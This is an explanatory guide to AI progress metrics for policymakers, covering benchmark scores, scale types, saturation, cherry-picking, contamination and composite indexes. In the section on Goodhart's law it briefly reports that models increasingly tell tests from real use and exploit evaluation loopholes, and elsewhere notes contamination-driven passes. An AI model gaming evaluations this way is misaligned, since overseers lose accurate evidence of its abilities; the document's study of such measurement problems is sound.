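# Which AI progress metrics to use when briefing policymakers and executives

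## What a progress metric is and what a briefing needs from it

A progress metric for artificial intelligence (AI) is a number, tracked over time, that summarises how capable AI systems are or how fast they improve. The most familiar are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Other metrics measure the computation that goes into a system, the price of completing a task, the length of job a system can finish, or the money AI earns. Researchers devised many of these metrics for other researchers, but advisers now use them to brief ministers, legislators, boards and chief executives. These audiences have little time and usually no training in the field, and they may set a budget or draft a law based on one chart.

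Any single number leaves a lot out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes AI capabilities as "jagged," meaning that the same system excels on difficult tests and fails at some basic tasks. To choose well among metrics, a briefer needs to know something about how the systems work and which calculations are valid for each metric.

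### How developers make a model, and how people use it

Most of these systems are built on language models. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight, and training sets these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run vast amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights to improve its prediction of the next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a word. Pretraining takes weeks or months and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting network predicts text it wasn't trained on, so a lower loss is better.

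Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The second stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from people choosing between answers or from a program checking that a sum is right or that code runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest assistants. He also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), can cover both stages.

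Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes in a request as tokens and produces its answer one token at a time. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and spending more computation on this step often raises the score. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface. The software that connects the model to its tools is called scaffolding. A score therefore reflects the model together with its scaffolding and the inference compute it was allowed, so two competent testers can get different results from the same weights. These test conditions matter more than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements during 2025 came increasingly from the second stage of training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas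 earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

### Inputs, abilities and effects

Metrics fall into three families: inputs, measured abilities and effects. Inputs are the resources developers use, such as training compute, investment and staff. Measured abilities are how well a system performs in tests. They include benchmark scores, composite indexes such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combine many benchmarks into one score per model, and the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which expresses ability as a length of task. They also include pretraining loss, though it tests the raw model on one narrow skill. Effects are changes outside the test, such as those in revenue, adoption, employment, accidents and crime.

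Some useful measures don't fit into a single family. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with access to an AI system and what others achieve without it, so it depends on both the system's ability and people's skill in using it. Cost per task, the money spent to get a result of a stated quality, depends on the system's ability and suppliers' prices. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three figures. The allocation of compute is an input, while the share of AI research that AI performs is both an effect inside the company and an input to the next model. How well people oversee the actions of AI agents fits none of the families, because it describes the company's control over its systems.

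We sort metrics into families because a gain in one doesn't guarantee a proportional gain in the next. More compute usually makes systems more capable, but not at a fixed rate, and a capable system affects the economy only after people build products around it and change their habits.

### The four questions a briefing has to answer

Most briefings mainly address four questions: what AI systems can do now, how fast that is changing, what dangers the systems pose, and how far they have spread through the economy. A metric that is good for answering one question can be nearly useless for another.

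The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This result clearly shows present ability, meaning what a system could do by the end of 2025. It is a limited measure of danger, since defenders can use the same skill to repair software, and the report describes it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

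In November 2026, Anthropic was reported to be developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). A listener can't tell from this measure of speed what the systems can do, because a weak system and a strong one can both improve at double last year's rate. The figure also needs a caveat, because the analysis behind the story, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

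To show how dangerous AI is, a briefer might count security incidents involving AI. This count is directly relevant to harm, but it is a bad guide to how fast AI is improving because it also rises when more criminals start using existing tools or when victims report more incidents.

Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, which is one part of its reach into the economy. It is weaker evidence of what AI can currently do, because sales can lag behind a model that is already good enough, or grow early because of hopes and subsidies. Revenue also doesn't capture all of AI's economic effects. Lewis (2026) observes in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, that AI companies' revenue and capital spending have been growing roughly exponentially while any effect on employment remains hard to discern.

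### "Better", "a bigger step" and "twice as good"

A metric needs a stronger type of scale to show how fast AI is improving than to show what it can do now. An ordinal scale only supports ranking. On an interval scale, each unit stands for the same amount, so differences can be compared. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one score is twice another.

| Scale | Temperature | Exam marks | What a briefer may say |
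|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hotter or colder to the touch | Place in class | "Better" |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Marks, if every mark stood for the same gain in knowledge | "A bigger step" |
| Ratio | Kelvin, which starts at absolute zero | Marks as a plain count of correct answers | "Twice as many", "50% more" |

Changing units shows why the distinctions are real. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is half as large as one from 100°C to 120°C, and it is still half as large in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 36). But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, and about 293 and 283 in kelvin, a difference of under 4%.

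Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics exam has 50% more marks than someone who gets 4, but that doesn't make her 50% better at mathematics. The mark is on a ratio scale as a count of correct answers, but it is only ordinal as a measure of mathematical ability. She is probably better, by an unknown amount. Lewis argues that the same is true of benchmark scores, so they can support "model A is better than model B" but cannot by themselves support "progress is accelerating" or "progress has stalled", which both compare the sizes of steps. The essay *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* reaches a similar conclusion about tests that pool assorted tasks and report the fraction solved. According to the essay, such scores are suitable for loose rankings and for marking milestones ("can a model do this yet?"), but not for claims such as being more than halfway to some goal. The essay is less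 critical of quantities with natural units, such as how much faster people work with AI than without.

Everyday judgement is a little less strict than this doctrine. Lewis grants that people can often put gaps in rough order without a unit. For example, the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than the United States and Iceland do. A briefer can likewise defend "this was a larger advance than the last one" as a judgement with reasons attached, but should not imply that the difference was measured.

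### Two steps from the score to what the reader cares about

Lewis uses two steps, which he calls hops, to explain why a runner's time supports claims about ratios and an exam mark doesn't. The first hop goes from the measurement to the thing measured, and the second goes from there to what people care about. A sprinter who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional because both hops are tight. The stopwatch measures speed over the distance, and speed over a short distance is nearly what "fast" means. In football the second hop is looser. Running speed still has a ratio scale, and faster players are on the whole better, but doubling a footballer's pace doesn't double his worth.

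Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 programming tasks. The 80% score measures the model's tendency to solve tasks of that kind, but a minister may care whether a department can maintain its software with fewer contractors.

Chance interferes with the first step. With a different hundred tasks the model might have solved 76, or 85. A confidence interval puts a size on this. For a score *s* on *n* tasks, the standard error, or typical size of the chance variation, is approximately

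√( *s* × (1 − *s*) / *n* )

which here is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 72% to 88%. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95 in every 100 such intervals would contain the model's true success rate. Say a rival scores 85%. Treating the two results as independent, the gap would have to exceed about 10.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% standard, so these tests do not show which model is better. With 1,000 tasks the threshold drops to about 3.3 points, and the same five-point gap would count. The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It makes no allowance for a model that met the questions during training, or for a test of the wrong thing.

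The second step depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argued that tests billed as measures of "general" ability cannot have construct validity, because every test is a finite set of items that somebody picked, and no such set can stand for everything. They objected to the label and did not deny that benchmarks are useful. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that test designers define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, and justify the construct validity of the result. When the second step is weak, the practical result is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions.

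A loose correlation supports claims about rankings better than claims about sizes. Lewis holds that "more likely to be better" carries through as long as both correlations are positive. He is right when both are fairly strong, but two weak positive correlations in a row can produce no overall correlation, or even a negative one. Claims about intervals and ratios need a relationship close to a law of nature.

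### Saturation, cherry-picking and compounding

A metric can be accurate and still leave a false impression. Three routes to that result recur with nearly every measure of AI.

A test is saturated when the top models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them or shows further gains. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 60% to 96% in two years, then to 97% in the third. A minister might conclude that AI has stalled, when the score could have risen by at most four points that year. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as saturated only if the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect. It uses "stagnation" for cases where the models score about the same but well below the ceiling, and there a new kind of model may still separate the scores. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks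 examined were saturated.

Cherry-picking means choosing the tests, settings, models or dates that favour a message and leaving out the rest. Suppose a company runs its new model on twenty tests, beats its rival on four, and publishes only those four. The published scores are accurate, but readers can't tell from them that the rival did better on most of the tests.

Compounding is growth or error that multiplies at each step, so a small difference in rate becomes a large difference in result. Suppose two advisers agree that a quantity is growing exponentially, but one thinks it doubles every six months and the other every four. Over three years, the first expects a 64-fold rise and the second a 512-fold rise. For an example with errors, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will finish a 100-step job without an error on about 37% of attempts. If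 it gets each step right 98% of the time, that falls to about 13%.

### When a measure becomes a target

All of this assumes that nobody is gaming the metric. Under what economists call Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to target it. At first, making a better model is the main way to raise a score, so score and ability rise together. Once sales, prestige or regulation depend on the score, developers have a reason to look for easier ways to raise it, such as training on tasks that resemble the test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) uses the slang term "benchmaxxing" for developers prioritizing high scores while their models lag in the abilities those scores should reflect. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, lists gaming and misaligned incentives among the systemic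 flaws of benchmarking, at a time when benchmarks are becoming more important in regulation.

A good result may also partly reflect test-taking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) criticizes oversight that relies on benchmarks for this reason.

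Making a benchmark a target can help a field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls benchmarks the rulers of AI, meaning that they both measure the field and govern it, and recalls that ImageNet, an image-classification contest, set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. But making a benchmark a target changes how much an outsider can infer from its scores.

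Pretraining loss may soon go through this change. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and hold at each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has caught up. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that a company bound by a limit on loss alone would have a reason to move effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, where abilities can grow while the base model's loss stays the same.

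## Benchmark scores

Companies announce new models with tables of benchmark scores, usually the percentage of tasks solved. So these scores are often the first evidence of progress that a minister or board member sees.

### How testers produce a score

Testers choose the tasks, the grading method, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and how much it may reason. For FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, these settings are public. Expert mathematicians wrote its problems, and a specialist may need days to solve one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model receives a problem, a tool for running Python code and a limit of one million tokens, and it must submit its answer once it has used 660,000. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing. Epoch scores models on 41 of the 43 problems, leaving out the two that are public, so each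 scored problem is worth about 2.4 percentage points.

The same model can get different scores under different settings, such as the number of attempts allowed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on an earlier version with 48 scored problems. Each run solved six (13%), but eight (17%) were solved in at least one run, a measure researchers call "pass@2". If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.7^*k*, which is 76% for four attempts and 94% for eight. The higher figure is fair where a program can pick out the correct attempt, as with computer-checked proofs, but it overstates the model's usefulness if a person would have to find the one good answer among eight.

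Access to tools also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert-level academic questions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% from reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search and code, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of HLE results. More reasoning usually raises scores too, but increases the cost per task.

Grading rules can change how models rank. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 9% of HLE's questions. It ranked at or near the top of several tests when an older model answered the questions it refused, but significantly lower where testers counted refusals as failures. Most tests also give no credit for "I don't know", a practice that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) criticises. A blind guess on a question with four options earns a quarter of a point on average, so a model that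 guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know".

### From floor to ceiling

Benchmark scores tend to start near the minimum, because nearly all the tasks are too hard, then climb and finally bunch together near the maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this pattern for MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 led with 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and the next two years brought only small gains, to 88.7% with GPT-4o and 90.2% with GPT-4.1. Companies then largely stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%.

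*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was meant to replace tests like MMLU. It contains 2,500 questions collected from specialists in dozens of fields. Phan, Gatti and colleagues tried each candidate question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. The best score at the start of 2025, 8%, was therefore low by design and does not mean that AI knew 8% of what experts know. By April 2026 the leading score was 44.7%, according to Lee. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

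This improvement is ninefold, or about 5.5-fold when measured from 13.4%, which Lee gives as the best score at HLE's release. Neither multiple describes a change in ability, because both depend on how thoroughly the organisers filtered out questions that models could already answer. The comparison also has to allow for tools, which added eight points to Mythos Preview's score.

Nobody knows exactly what the highest achievable score on HLE is. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not every repair involved a wrong answer, since the checkers also recorded faults in the worked explanations. Still, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. Faulty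 questions therefore probably account for some of the remaining quarter of HLE that models still get wrong.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% at the benchmark's launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That is 40 of 41 problems. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven others in June 2026. The revision fixed errors in 42% of problems across all of FrontierMath, which raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

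In the same month that Astra nearly finished Tier 4, it scored 3% on a new test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. An adviser could truthfully tell a minister that the best AI scores either 98% or 3% in advanced mathematics, depending on the test.

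The 3% result was for one budget and one set of models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Solutions found outside the official runs don't count towards any model's score.

### What five points are worth

A rise in a benchmark score from 90% to 95% halves the errors, from 10 in 100 to 5 in 100, though it looks small on a chart. A rise from 50% to 55% is also five points, but it removes only a tenth of the errors. If a benefits office used an AI system to process 20,000 letters a month, with the same error rates as on the test, either improvement would prevent 1,000 mistakes a month. The first would reduce the mistakes left for staff to catch from 2,000 to 1,000, which might let the office reassign half its checkers. The second would reduce them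 only from 10,000 to 9,000.

Faulty questions hide part of the gain. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the share of MMLU questions missed fell from 11.3% to 9.8%, a drop of 13%. If 6.5% of the questions are impossible to get right, the avoidable misses fell from 4.8% to 3.3%, a drop of 31%. (This is a rough calculation, since a model can match a wrong answer key by luck.)

Closer to the ceiling, scores barely rise even when models improve a lot. Suppose three successive models answer 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% of the sound questions correctly, each making a tenth as many errors as the last. On a test with 6.5% faulty questions, they would score 92.6%, 93.4% and 93.5%. Three equally capable models could produce much the same line on a chart. A flat line near the ceiling is therefore not evidence of whether progress has stopped or continued. On FrontierMath Tier 4, even a perfect model could beat Astra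 by only one problem.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also reach its ceiling well below 100%, as happened with SWE-bench, the best-known test of programming. SWE-bench uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it passes if its fix satisfies hidden automated tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 that seemed sound. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard entry in model launch announcements.

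OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the test. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those audited. In one task, the hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

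That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If no model could honestly pass any of them, the ceiling would be about 84%, barely above the best score. The true share of flawed tasks could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, now labels the test "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but leading models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model could still score 80% because some broken tasks had checks so limited that an incomplete repair could pass. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because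 some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### The Y-axis argument

Even if every question were sound and every test fair, plotting scores over time would still be a problem, because the designer's choice of tasks determines the shape of the curve. Suppose tasks come in five levels of difficulty, and four models are released a year apart, each mastering exactly one more level than the last. Here is how they would score on three tests of 100 tasks each.

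| Tasks at levels 1 to 5 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Progress seems to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Steady |
| 10, 60, 15, 10, 5 | 10% | 70% | 85% | 95% | Slowing down |
| 5, 10, 15, 60, 10 | 5% | 15% | 30% | 90% | Speeding up |

All three tests rank the models correctly. But the third-year model is "more than halfway there" on two tests and less than a third of the way on the other, and whether progress appears to be slowing depends on the chart. The first test isn't neutral either, since the step from level 1 to level 2 may not be as large as the step from level 4 to level 5. This is the Y-axis argument for treating scores on a mixed set of tasks as only a ranking.

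How much a new model improves on an old one can depend on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 69.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. On FrontierCode, a harder programming test from the company Cognition, they scored 29.3% and 13.4%. Fable 5 therefore solved 16% more tasks than Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and more than twice as many on FrontierCode.

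Combining many tests may cancel out their individual errors, which is the main reason to build composite indexes. Epoch AI observes that benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across seemingly unrelated subjects, and considers trends in an index combining them very useful for detecting an acceleration in AI progress. The errors would not cancel out if the tests shared a bias, for instance because designers all wrote tasks just beyond the reach of current models.

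A count is also arguably meaningful when each task matters in itself. A solution to any of the 68 Erdős conjectures would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person had produced it, so two solutions are worth two papers. But the percentage still depends heavily on which problems were chosen. Bloom, who chose them, calls the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement", and seven of the problems concern the same kind of object, a Sidon set. He thinks it unlikely that one insight would settle all seven, but if it did, the score would rise by ten percentage points.

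The Y-axis argument is also easy to overstate. Going from two or three solved problems to 40 out of 41 is clearly a large advance, even without a natural unit. The argument is most persuasive against claims about the slope of a single curve or the distance left to some goal, and briefers should avoid both kinds of claim.

### How true scores add up to a false picture

Cherry-picking can happen at several stages, beginning with the choice of which tests to put first. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* opens with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a cybersecurity test. A 40-row table further down shows Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on HLE (57.2% to 65.0%) and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (61.2 to 65.7). This is a mild case, because OpenAI published those results itself. Even so, an adviser who copied only the opening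 lines would give a minister three near-perfect scores without mentioning that a rival was ahead on other measures. The HLE row also has no entry for OpenAI's previous model, so readers can't tell how much the company improved on that test.

#### Many attempts, one published

A company can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's rating statistically from these votes. The study used 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

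The website let a few companies test versions of their models privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. To see how much this could help, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other developers would have ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

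The 17-point gap between the identical copies was due to chance and fell within the margin of error of about 20 points either side. But such chance differences bias published scores upward when a company can test several models and publish only the best score. A margin of 20 points corresponds to a standard error of roughly 10, so if a company entered 27 identical models with independent errors of that size, the highest score would on average be about 20 points, or two standard errors, above their true level. Choosing the best of several different models is sensible, but the winner's published score is still likely to be inflated unless new votes replace the ones used to choose it.

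Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received under 30%. In an experiment, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Most of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and felt disadvantaged by it. However, the experiment with identical models is simple enough for others to repeat.

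#### Unequal settings

Scores in the same row of a table may come from different procedures. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own testing software, which changed two settings. With the benchmark's standard software, the same model scored 62.7% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). OpenAI argues that its settings better match real use. That may be right, but a fair comparison would then give rival models a set-up that suits them equally well.

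For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction asking for "clean, mergeable code". It disclosed this in a footnote and said it had not tuned the wording for the test. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set of version 1.1, against 53.5% for Claude Fable 5, so a small change in prompting could decide which model scored higher. OpenAI also notes that each score is the maximum at any level of reasoning effort, so a customer who uses a cheaper setting may see worse results.

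Benchmark versions also matter. At its launch, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it the next month. A chart labelled only "FrontierCode" could make it look as if Anthropic's models nearly doubled their score and then got worse, when the main change was in the test.

#### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers. It is hard to avoid when the tasks come from public websites. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw out details that a model could give only if it had seen the answer. All three models could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one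 repair when given little more than the task's identification number.

A model's ability to recite some answers doesn't show how much its score is inflated. The flawed tasks provide better evidence, because already knowing the answer is almost the only way to pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned an option that the instructions left out but the project's later release notes described.

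Testing models on new questions can also help show whether they memorized the answers to old ones. Astra scored 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that used only software flaws from the previous three months. Some of that gap may come from harder tasks rather than memorization. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol fell further, from 78.5% to 5.5%, but Astra scored higher on both versions.

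### Whether the test resembles the job

A clean score on sound questions can still fail to measure what the reader cares about. *Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review behind the advice on construct validity, shows how often benchmark designers fail to check this. The reviewers narrowed 46,114 conference papers to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then examined how the designers of each benchmark defined the ability being tested, chose and scored the tasks, and justified their claims.

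*Measuring what Matters* reports that 78.2% of the benchmark papers it reviewed defined the ability they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. So when two models' scores differ by a point or two, the benchmark's paper usually doesn't help readers judge whether the difference is due to chance.

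The review shows how a reasonable-looking choice can go wrong. Some designers borrow questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on those questions wouldn't predict how well a model performs on problems with larger numbers. The review covers only academic papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many of the tests companies now cite. When two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately well.

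METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) directly measures the gap between passing a test and doing the job in programming. In open-source projects, volunteers called maintainers decide whether to accept each proposed code change. METR had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier.

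The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much these decisions vary. METR therefore expressed the AI results as a share of that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores on average. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some had poor style, but others failed to fix the fault or broke other parts of the program.

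The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after comments, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The study therefore doesn't show that AI can do only half of what the benchmark suggests. METR also found signs that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it calls this evidence weak, and the difference shrinks when the analysis includes only the leading models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. A briefer can use the study to explain why a score of 80% doesn't mean that AI resolves 80% of a software team's problems, but not to work out how much to lower newer models' scores.

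FrontierCode 2.0 is meant to close this gap by grading AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. This makes the test more like the actual job, but it is subject to the same disagreements among maintainers that METR encountered.

### Better tests and better reporting

Keeping questions secret is the most direct defence against contamination. HLE has a private set for detecting models that have memorised the public questions, and nearly all of FrontierMath is private. But secrecy depends on who holds the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 scored problems in the earlier version of Tier 4. Epoch AI held back the other 20, so results on the two sets could be compared. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in its two runs, including five that OpenAI had never seen. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that access helped.

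Independent testers can deal with unequal settings by running every model the same way. In February 2026 the organisers of SWE-bench ran the current models through the same small agent. Willison (2026) welcomed this in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because most published results come from the companies that make the models. Reruns can also support a company's figures. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes reproducing the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

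Rerun scores also depend on the test settings. When Epoch AI upgraded its software and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly although the models hadn't changed. Epoch now shows only results from the new set-up on its main chart, and it deletes each project's later history so that models can't look up the human-written fix. Reruns also don't correct flawed questions, since every model gets the same ones. For example, the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's score on a test that OpenAI later judged to be about 30% broken.

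Refreshing a test can fix errors and remove questions that models may have memorised, but it breaks the trend line unless someone scores older models again on the new version. Under the plan for FrontierMath Erdős, testers can remove conjectures solved before a model's training data ends, because that data may include the solutions, and compare all the models on the conjectures that remain.

For a non-expert audience, milestones are often clearer than percentages. A minister can understand "In September 2026 the best model solved two of 68 open research problems, with $300 to spend on each", but might misread a score of 3% as 3% of the way to some goal. Milestones are easy to cherry-pick, though. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". He added that companies often leave out the cost,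 the number of attempts and how much human experts helped. A milestone in a briefing should include those details and the number of problems the model tried and failed to solve.

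## Composite capability indexes

Composite indexes combine many benchmarks into one score per model. Researchers built them partly because any single test stops tracking progress once models saturate it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives examples of tests that are too hard or too easy to distinguish two models. GPT-2 was much better than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

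The other reason is that testers rarely run all models on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' data covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but includes only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about 19%. Averaging each model's available scores would favor models tested on easier benchmarks.

### How an index turns scores into points

Exam boards have a similar problem when students sit different papers, and many of them solve it with item response theory (IRT). IRT is a set of statistical models that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies it to AI, treating each benchmark as a single question on which a model can earn part of a mark. The core of the index is one equation:

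score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, measured in the same units. The slope, α, sets how sharply the benchmark separates models that are close in capability. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

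Statisticians estimate capability by working backwards from the score. With α = 1, the gap *C* − *D* is the natural logarithm of the score divided by the share missed. A score of 27% gives ln(0.27/0.73), so the model is about 1 unit below the benchmark. A score of 50% puts it level with the benchmark, and 88% puts it about 2 units above. One more unit would raise the score only to 95%. The 7 percentage points from 88% to 95% therefore count as much as the 23 points from 27% to 50%, which is how an index allows for the compression of scores near the top of a test.

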